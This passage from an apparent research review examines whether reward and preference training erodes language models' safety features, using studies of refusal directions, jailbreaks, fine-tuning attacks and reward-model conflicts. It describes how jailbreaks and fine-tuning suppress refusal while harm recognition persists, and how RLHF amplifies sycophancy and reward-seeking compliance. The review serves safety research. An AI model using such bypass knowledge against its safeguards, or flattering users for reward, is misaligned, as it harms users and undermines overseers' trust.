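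In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models. Setting only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which pushed towards toxicity. The value vectors again barely moved, which supports the finding that DPO leaves toxic features in place, but the results weaken the idea that a handful of neurons control the outcome. Toxic neurons mattered most in GPT-2, the model where seven key vectors were enough to undo the training.

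The toxicity work shows that preference training can change behaviour a good deal without rewriting the features involved. But safety training is meant to suppress those features, while the claim about RLHF concerns features that protect the model, so the work does not show that a protective feature would survive reward training.

### A partisan direction before and after alignment

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looks for the same pattern in politics by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, Instruct. Tam notes that Meta used no reinforcement learning at any stage of this model's post-training, so this is not a study of RLHF. Meta used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training) and DPO.

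Tam projected the base and Instruct models' activations on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", onto a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets in layer 18 of the Instruct model. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct model. The base model's continuations often took a side, while the Instruct model listed arguments from several sides. A sparse autoencoder yielded five features with recognisable political content, including one for attacks on President Biden. These fired occasionally in the base model, but on none of the 84 prompts in the Instruct model.

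Tam then added single features to the activations while the models generated text. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training stopped partisan features from affecting the text but left the features intact.

The steering experiment is good evidence that the path from the features to the output became weaker, but not that training eliminated it. In earlier steering experiments that Tam cites, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts. At the same nominal strength, the whole direction moves the partisan score by 12, compared with 1.46 for the anti-Biden feature, so steering with single features may have been too weak to reverse the stance. A companion study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), also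 finds that the Instruct model's answers lean towards the user's party when the model infers one.

The evidence that the features stayed intact is weaker still. Tam points out that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but adding the same vector to any two models would do that. The direction comes from the Instruct model, and Tam accepts that the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship. On an average prompt, only 28% of the active autoencoder features were the same in the two models. So alignment training changed the representation considerably, as well as its effect on the text.

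### Recognising harm and refusing it

For safety, the equivalent question is whether a model can recognise harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's instruction to mark where it ends. Without these tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

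At each position, Zhao and colleagues built one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. Harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted were closer to the harmful, refused cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmless, accepted cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

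Clusters alone do not show that the harmfulness and refusal signals work differently. The difference between the cluster centres at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers distinguished them by appending a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

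The second half of that result is less convincing. Under the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what counted as refusal in this test. The researchers replied that it meant answering "No", and that the refusal direction mostly brings out refusal words directly. A direction that makes such words more likely could produce "No" regardless of how the model had interpreted the request. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would not cause it.

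If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. A detector they built from that signal caught 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built for detection.

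Some jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (2026), a follow-up, also finds separable harmfulness and refusal directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to answer. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model to couple the two directions.

The separation also complicates the claim about RLHF, because "the feature behind safe behaviour" could now mean either signal. Reward training might leave the harmfulness signal intact but damage the refusal direction, which the ablation experiments showed models depend on. This would count as damage if the refusal direction is considered a safety feature, but as a lost connection if it is considered part of the route from recognition to output.

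### Suppressed safety in reasoning models

Reasoning models allow a more direct test because they often answer harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models that did well on safety tests, including the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Qwen3 was also trained with rewards for correct answers (RLVR), so such training does not always produce the drop.

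The researchers traced the drop in the refusal score to a small set of attention heads. Removing 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10% on both plain and adversarial prompts. They also fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate its written reasoning) on 700 safety examples where the score fell furthest. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the attack success rate fell from 19% to 6% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 6% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by 1 point or less.

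Yin and colleagues' probe may have partly learned to detect harmful topics, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. The high score during reasoning could then show recognition of harm more than an intention to refuse. The effect of removing heads does not depend on how one interprets the probe.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that over-active reasoning masks safety, which in the toy example would mean a larger $c$. They first tried adding a few example refusals to the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's prompt. This cut its harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, from 29% to 1%, but also lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 88% to 77%.

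To test the masking idea, Li and colleagues removed weights that matter for reasoning. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives, $S = |W| \cdot \|X\|_2$. They then set to zero the weights that scored in the top 40% on reasoning data, except those also in the top 30% on safety data. Harmful answers became much rarer, whereas removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

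A model without its reasoning weights is of little use, so they used it only as a target. Their method, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA adapters on the full model with two losses, summed over every fifth layer $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \sum_i \big\|M^{(i)}_{\mathrm{new}}(x_{\mathrm{harm}}) - M^{(i)}_{\mathrm{pruned}}(x_{\mathrm{harm}} + s)\big\|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \sum_i \big\|M^{(i)}_{\mathrm{new}}(x_{\mathrm{task}}) - M^{(i)}_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{\mathrm{task}})\big\|$$

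The alignment loss pulls the activations on harmful prompts towards those of the pruned model, which also receives a short safety reminder $s$. The retention loss keeps the activations on reasoning problems unchanged. Training begins with all the weight on the alignment loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. It takes 300 steps and needs no written examples of safe answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
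|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% | 81% → 80% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% | 83% → 81% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% | 78% → 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% | 85% → 84% |

On XSTest's safe prompts, the models refused 2–3% before SafeReAct and 3–4% after it, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. The method also worked on a medical model, whose harmful answers fell from 66% to 6% while its score on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%.

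These numbers are striking, but they don't quite establish that an old safety mechanism came back. Li and colleagues say that the R1-distilled models were not built on safety-aligned ones, so it is unclear what safety mechanism their reasoning training could have hidden. OpenThinker is a better test because its developers started from a safety-aligned chat model. The researchers also chose how much to prune based on JailbreakBench results, which makes pruning look somewhat more effective on that benchmark. Both benchmarks in the table consist of plain requests, so the scores do not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Most of the models learned to reason by imitation. One exception, QwQ-32B, was trained with RLVR, and its harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 23% to 2%.

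### Readable features and cheap repairs

Much of the evidence that the features survive comes from probes, and a probe can score well by detecting something other than the intended feature. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy on held-out data from their training datasets. On other datasets, accuracy often fell sharply. For one probe on Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on the harmful prompts in *HarmBench*, so the probe labelled nearly all of them harmless.

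The researchers kept the phrasing of harmful prompts but made the content harmless, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still labelled most of these prompts harmful. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

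Better test data can fix part of this problem. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the earliest checkpoints' scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the scores then rose during training. This looks more like a model gradually learning to represent harm. But a probe that reads $h$ in the toy example still gives the same result whether $a$ is 1 or 0. The OLMo post also used the directions for steering, which tests whether they affect the output. Directions from late in pre-training had a modest effect on the finished chat model, and directions from after post-training had a much larger one.

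Restoring safety with a few examples is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the model can use the features it still has. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tuned safe models on 100 harmless examples, which made them answer harmful requests, and then brought the attack success rate back to 0% with only ten safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single safety example to patch models that had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful ones. Results varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the safety example. One refusal seems unlikely to teach a model what is harmful across many subjects, so most of that knowledge was probably still there.

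Some repairs involve no training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" substantially reduced harmful answers, and took this as a sign that the safety representations had survived. But a model that has just written an apology may well refuse any request, so this test also needs to be run on harmless prompts. *R1-ACT* (2025) instructed reasoning models to judge whether a request was harmful before answering, which made them safer. This is a better test because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

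Another possible explanation for quick relearning is that refusal is easy to learn. A useful control would be to give the same ten examples to a base model that never had safety training. If it learned to refuse just as well, the fine-tuned model's quick recovery would be weak evidence that its features survived. The results on R1-distilled models make this a real possibility.

The two views predict different results from repair. If RLHF only weakens the connection between recognition and refusal, a small intervention, such as removing a few attention heads or training on a few examples, should restore robustness, even against kinds of harm and attack that the repair did not include. If RLHF has destroyed the features, a few examples might teach the model to refuse similar requests, but new attacks should still succeed. A repair would also have to avoid the rise in over-refusal that came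 with steering in late R2D2 checkpoints.

Yin and colleagues come closest to this test because they include adversarial prompts. However, their 700 training examples came from the same collection as those prompts, and they tested the repaired models for reasoning ability but not for over-refusal. The claim is about robustly trained models that RLHF has made easier to attack, and none of these repair experiments started with such a model.

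## The view that the two objectives want different things

On this view, a model could become easier to jailbreak after RLHF because RLHF rewards something other than resistance to jailbreaks. Something inside the network must change for its behaviour to change, but even a perfect training algorithm would produce that internal change, because it would follow from what the training rewarded.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "competing objectives" for cases in which a prompt sets a model's safety training against its training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. RLHF and robustness training could compete because RLHF maximises an average over prompts, while robustness training is meant to limit the harm from the worst ones. RLHF may also give a high reward to a helpful answer where safety requires a refusal.

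### Average performance and the worst case

The average and the worst case can conflict even in a very simple task. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which very high average accuracy rules out robustness. They compared two quantities that training can minimise, the expected loss and the expected adversarial loss:

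$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\Big]$$

In the adversarial loss, an adversary changes each input before it reaches the classifier. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the adversary can make. Here, it can move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.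 A classifier trained for accuracy will use this average, because $x_1$ alone is only 95% accurate.

An adversary who can move each feature by 0.06 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label. This changes the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The first feature, $x_1$, is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

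Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this trade-off. If its ordinary error rate is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate under attack. An attacked input with a correct $x_1$ looks exactly like an ordinary input from the opposite class with an incorrect $x_1$, so a classifier can get the first right only by getting the second wrong. Ordinary inputs with an incorrect $x_1$ make up 5% of the data. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of these, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

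More data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself. In experiments on real images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when the full datasets were used.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of shortcuts, correlations that help in one environment and fail in another. It recommends relying on features that cause the outcome, because these stay predictive when conditions change. In the example above, switching to the dependable feature would lower ordinary accuracy by about five points.

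The RLHF objective resembles the expected loss, while the objectives of R2D2 and latent adversarial training resemble the adversarial loss. In RLHF, many weak cues, such as alarming words or a hostile tone, could together predict when a refusal will get more reward than an answer. An attacker can change all of these cues at once by rewording the request. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

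The theorem does not apply directly to chat models. Tsipras and colleagues chose a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly, whereas a careful reader can usually recognise a request for bomb-making instructions however it is worded. Jailbreaks also don't have to be small changes to an input. The argument therefore makes a conflict between average reward and robustness plausible, but it does not prove that the conflict must exist in chat models.

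Averaging causes problems even when developers include safety in the objective. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, alongside the usual reward model. Limiting the harm score of every answer would be ideal but is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average score.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". Suppose that any cost above zero is unsafe, and a model's answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. The same thing happened when the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was −6.92, but the cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe.

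Their method penalises $\max(C, 0)$, where $C$ is the cost of an answer, so a very safe answer cannot make up for an unsafe one. The share of unsafe answers fell to 9%, and the helpfulness score ended slightly above the starting model's, whereas Safe RLHF had lowered it. Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and safety therefore came from averaging the costs.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, comparing the policy with a reference model at every quantile, from the safest answers to the most harmful. The paper reports safer answers than Safe RLHF gives, including on *HarmBench*, which was not in the training data, and competitive helpfulness.

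Research on reinforcement learning outside language models suggests that such control depends on whether policies can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined policies whose average cost was within a set budget. In three simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Tightening the constraint did not fix this in the task with the most hazards. Controlling the worst episodes worked in locomotion tasks, where policies often produced safe, high-reward episodes. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare.

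For a chat model, the equivalent of a safe episode with high reward would be a useful, harmless answer. The conflict is harder to avoid if the only safe response to a prompt is an unpopular refusal. These methods deal with the worst outcomes on prompts like those used in training, so their protection may not carry over to an unfamiliar jailbreak.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

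The content of the reward can also create a conflict. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would score about 50%, so training on helpfulness data had produced a preference for the more harmful answer.

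Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the source of this conflict inside the networks. They started with three small language models from each of the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Using the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, they trained helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed reward models from each, with three random seeds per type, for a total of 54 reward models.

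The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher, averaged over models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test pairs | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0% | 96% | 42% |
| XSTest, refusal is better | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest, answering is better | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Ordinary chat (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87% | 18% | 88% |
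| Chat with an attractive wrong answer (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23% | 74% | 21% |

The helpful-only reward models almost never scored refusing a dangerous request higher than complying with it. A policy trained to maximise such a reward would learn to comply even if none of its features were damaged. Mixed training helped, but the models still scored the wrong answer higher for most of the dangerous requests.

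Tanwar and Atanasova measure how much of the specialised models' ability a mixed model retains. They take the pairs that at least one specialised model judged correctly and calculate the share that the mixed model also judged correctly. This retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It was about 0.95 on two sets of ordinary chat comparisons, but between 0.24 and 0.48 on LLMBar's adversarial sets. "Adversarial" here means that the worse answer looks better, not that the pairs involve jailbreaks.

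They conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers and that mixed training loses much of this robustness. But the table shows that the harmless-only models also preferred the worse answer in 82% of the easy chat pairs. These models may have given lower scores to any answer that looked helpful, which works only when the helpful-looking answer is wrong. If so, low retention on LLMBar would reflect the loss of a crude bias more than of a skill.

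To study the internal conflict, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in the helpful-only and harmless-only models, each on its own kind of data. Of the neurons selected in at least one model, about half were selected in both. Random selection within the same layers gave an overlap of 30%. Some of the extra overlap may arise because the models came from the same pre-trained network, and neurons that are highly active on almost any text would appear in both groups.

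Setting the shared neurons to zero lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about a point or less.

In another ablation, Tanwar and Atanasova removed the harmless-only model's selected neurons. This lowered its accuracy on most harmlessness tests, but raised it from 6% to 33% on XSTest pairs where answering was better. They infer that neurons serving one objective suppress the other, but the ablation could also have raised accuracy by weakening the model's preferences, since it pushed the reward scores closer to zero. A model that is right 6% of the time strongly prefers the wrong answer, so anything that weakens its preferences will move its accuracy towards 50%.

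Activation patching gives better evidence of conflict. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from either the helpful-only or the harmless-only model, and recorded whether the mixed model's accuracy rose or fell. They scored the result +1 if both sources changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09. So the two kinds of training pushed the same neurons in opposite directions for judgements about harm, with little sign of this for judgements about helpfulness.

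It is unclear how far this applies to large reward models. On held-out comparisons, the mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than the specialised versions, but the gap was only about 1 point for the largest. For the largest GPT-2 model it was still about 6 points, so size is not the only factor. Bai and colleagues also found that larger preference models were less sensitive to the mixture, and suggested that they might be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

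Much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness could disappear if the reward model distinguished ordinary requests from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The helpfulness data come largely from the first kind and the harmlessness data from the second, so the model can reward help in one case and refusal in the other without contradiction. The objectives conflict only when they reward different answers to the same prompt, as when a user wants harmful help and would rate a refusal poorly.

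*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that even among models with strong overall scores, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa. But these rankings are relative, so a model could rank low on harmlessness and still judge it well.

### How reward changes the rate of safe answers

For a given reward, one can calculate how RLHF would change the rate of safe answers if training reached the optimum of its objective. Take a single prompt. Let $g(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, and let $s(y)$ be 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is

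$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(y) = e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a difference in reward changes the weight.

The safe rate under the new policy is the average of $s$ with these weights, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[sw]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the old safe rate gives

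$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[sw] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

If the reference model's safe answers have higher weights on average than its unsafe ones, the covariance is positive and the safe rate rises; if they have lower weights, the safe rate falls.

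*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for RLVR. It states the result as an upper bound on the size of the change, although the algebra gives an equality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the equality for RLHF and for any bounded measure of behaviour, not just safety.

Cho and colleagues assume that the model first picks one of a finite number of "token paths", or patterns of response, and that the path determines the probabilities of a correct answer and a safe one. The formula holds without this assumption if $g$ and $s$ refer to complete answers, as they do here, but only if training reaches the exact optimum.

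Suppose a model can respond to a borderline request with a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. The table shows how the probability of each response changes under a reward that favours help of either kind.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Safe help | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Unsafe help | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
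| Safe rate | | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the weights are $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ for refusal, $e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$ for safe help and $e^{3.6} \approx 36.6$ for unsafe help. Their average under the reference model is 8.30. The covariance is about −2.83, so the safe rate falls by about 2.83/8.30 ≈ 0.34. Safe help becomes more common, but unsafe help increases far more.

The result depends heavily on the reward for unsafe help. If that reward were about 0.41 instead of 0.9, the safe rate at $\beta = 0.25$ would stay at 0.90. This break-even reward is above the average reward for safe answers, 0.33, because the exponential weights favour the safe answers with the highest rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the break-even reward falls to about 0.35. A reward of 0.38 for unsafe help would therefore make the model slightly less safe at $\beta = 1$, where the KL penalty is stronger, and slightly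 safer at $\beta = 0.25$. Shapira and colleagues likewise point out that stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of a change.

Even if safe and unsafe help both received a reward of 0.9, the safe rate at $\beta = 0.25$ would still fall to about 0.77. Refusals are safe but receive little reward, so they lose probability, and much of it goes to unsafe help. A reward for general helpfulness can therefore reduce safety even when it doesn't favor unsafe help over safe help.

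The size of this effect also depends on the reference model. If it gave unsafe help only once in 10,000 answers, with refusals and safe help in the same proportions as before, the original rewards would raise that rate to about 7 in 10,000 at $\beta = 0.25$, but to about 11% at $\beta = 0.05$. Training would also have to sample the rare unsafe answer before reinforcing it. A model that already refuses harmful requests very reliably is therefore safer from this effect, at least on the training prompts and under a reasonably strong penalty.

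Errors in a reward model have a similarly large effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between training on an ideal reward and on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the error divided by $\beta$. In the example, if the correct reward for unsafe help were 0.41, a reward model that scored it 0.9 would multiply the odds of unsafe help by about 7 at $\beta = 0.25$ but only by about 1.6 at $\beta = 1$.

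If reward and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and the safe rate stays the same. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed verifiable rewards can meet this condition, for instance by giving zero reward outside the target task. If every answer to a harmful request earns zero, complying earns no more than refusing. But verifiable rewards do not guarantee independence. A reward based on whether code runs could be higher for working malware than for a refusal if the training set included requests for malware.

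When independence does not hold, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the example at $\beta = 0.25$, it allows a change of up to 1.23, although no rate can change by more than 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested the formula's main prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As predicted, taking more samples increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and reduced it on prompts where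 correcting answers did. However, this test only selected among answers and did not train the model.

Rewards based on user satisfaction can similarly favour compliance. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that plain refusals and cautionary phrases lowered one such reward. In some settings, asking the user a question raised it, so a model could increase its reward without doing anything harmful. The paper concludes that the reward allowed harmful behaviour but did not force it.

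Training on human preferences can also make a model safer. Harmlessness data may lower the reward for unsafe help, which would explain why Bai and colleagues' policies were harder to attack when their training included such data. Even in theory, then, RLHF could make a model either more or less safe.

Real training does not reach the optimum in the formula. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. The formula may still predict the direction of a change, but the actual change could be much larger or smaller, and a method that falls short on reward is not necessarily safer. With a penalty as weak as the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the optimum would put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, so the actual result depends heavily on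 when training stops.

### From training prompts to jailbreaks

The formula applies to one training prompt at a time and treats the policy as a separate distribution for each prompt. If a model could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, the RLHF objective would not favor changing its response to an unseen jailbreak.

But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that changes its answers to ordinary requests may also change its answers to jailbreaks. Whether it does depends on how the network produces the new answers, which again raises the question about features.

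The refusal score from the earlier toy example, $s = ah - c$, shows why the reward alone does not settle this. The strength of the harmfulness feature is $h$, its weight is $a$, and the push towards answering is $c$. Let $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. A harmless request with alarming words has $h = 1$ and a jailbreak has $h = 1.5$, so the scores are 0.5 and 1, and the model refuses both. Suppose RLHF rewards answering the harmless request, and the jailbreak is not among the training prompts.

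Training could raise $c$ to 1.6. The scores would fall to −0.6 and −0.1, so the model would answer both requests. The model could instead learn to represent the harmless request more accurately, lowering its $h$ to 0.3. That request's score would then be −0.2, while the jailbreak's would stay at 1. Both changes earn the same reward in training, but only raising $c$ makes the model easier to jailbreak. So even a reward that never favours a harmful answer could reduce robustness, through the internal changes that the other two views describe.

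The views still differ over how much the content of the reward should matter. If the conflict lies mainly in the objectives, a reward that credits good refusals should remove most of the harm, and a reward unrelated to safety should cause little. Cho and colleagues' experiments fit the second prediction, since safety largely held up under rewards for mathematics and coding. If large weight changes themselves damage features, safety could suffer under almost any reward that moves the model far enough.

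## How far representations move under reward training

The three views also lead to different predictions about the features. If RLHF damages the features, they should weaken or change direction. If it only reduces their influence on the output, they should stay mostly the same. If the problem is conflicting objectives, any changes should depend on what is rewarded.

No published study appears to have tracked refusal or harmfulness features through PPO or GRPO with a reward model learned from human preferences. Work on over-optimisation has shown that PPO changes hidden states, but did not track safety features. The closest measurements come from models trained on mathematics rewards, open models released at several stages of training, and preference training without reinforcement learning.

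### What each measure can detect

If researchers use the same probe throughout training, its accuracy may fall even when the distinction it detects, such as harmful versus harmless, has only rotated to another direction. A new probe trained at each checkpoint can still find the distinction.

Cosine similarity measures how far a direction has turned. In a model with 2,048 numbers per activation, the cosine of two random directions is usually within 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.7 therefore means much of the old direction remains, even though the direction has turned about 45 degrees.

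The choice of prompts also affects the measured direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed a refusal direction from small random samples of prompts, and the recomputed directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original. But a direction computed from refusals of harmless requests had a cosine of only about 0.1 with one computed from refusals of harmful requests. A fall in cosine from 1 to 0.95 during training may therefore be noise, and two papers that use different prompts could report very different directions for the same model.

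Principal angles extend the comparison to subspaces, which matters if several directions control refusal. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. The floor and a wall of a room meet in a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The average, 45 degrees, doesn't show that the two planes share a direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular.

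Effective rank measures how concentrated a feature is. One version, stable rank, starts from a matrix $M$ whose rows are the differences between each harmful prompt's activation and the average harmless one:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of these differences along perpendicular directions. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3. Stable rank does not depend on where the directions point, so refusal could move to a completely different direction without changing it.

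Only an intervention shows whether a model uses a direction. Researchers can also apply a direction from one stage of training at another to see whether it has the same effect. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with base models and their tuned versions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed similar and still worked when transferred. The refusal direction changed much more. The tuned models' refusal direction worked in the base models, but the base models' direction had only a limited effect in the tuned ones.

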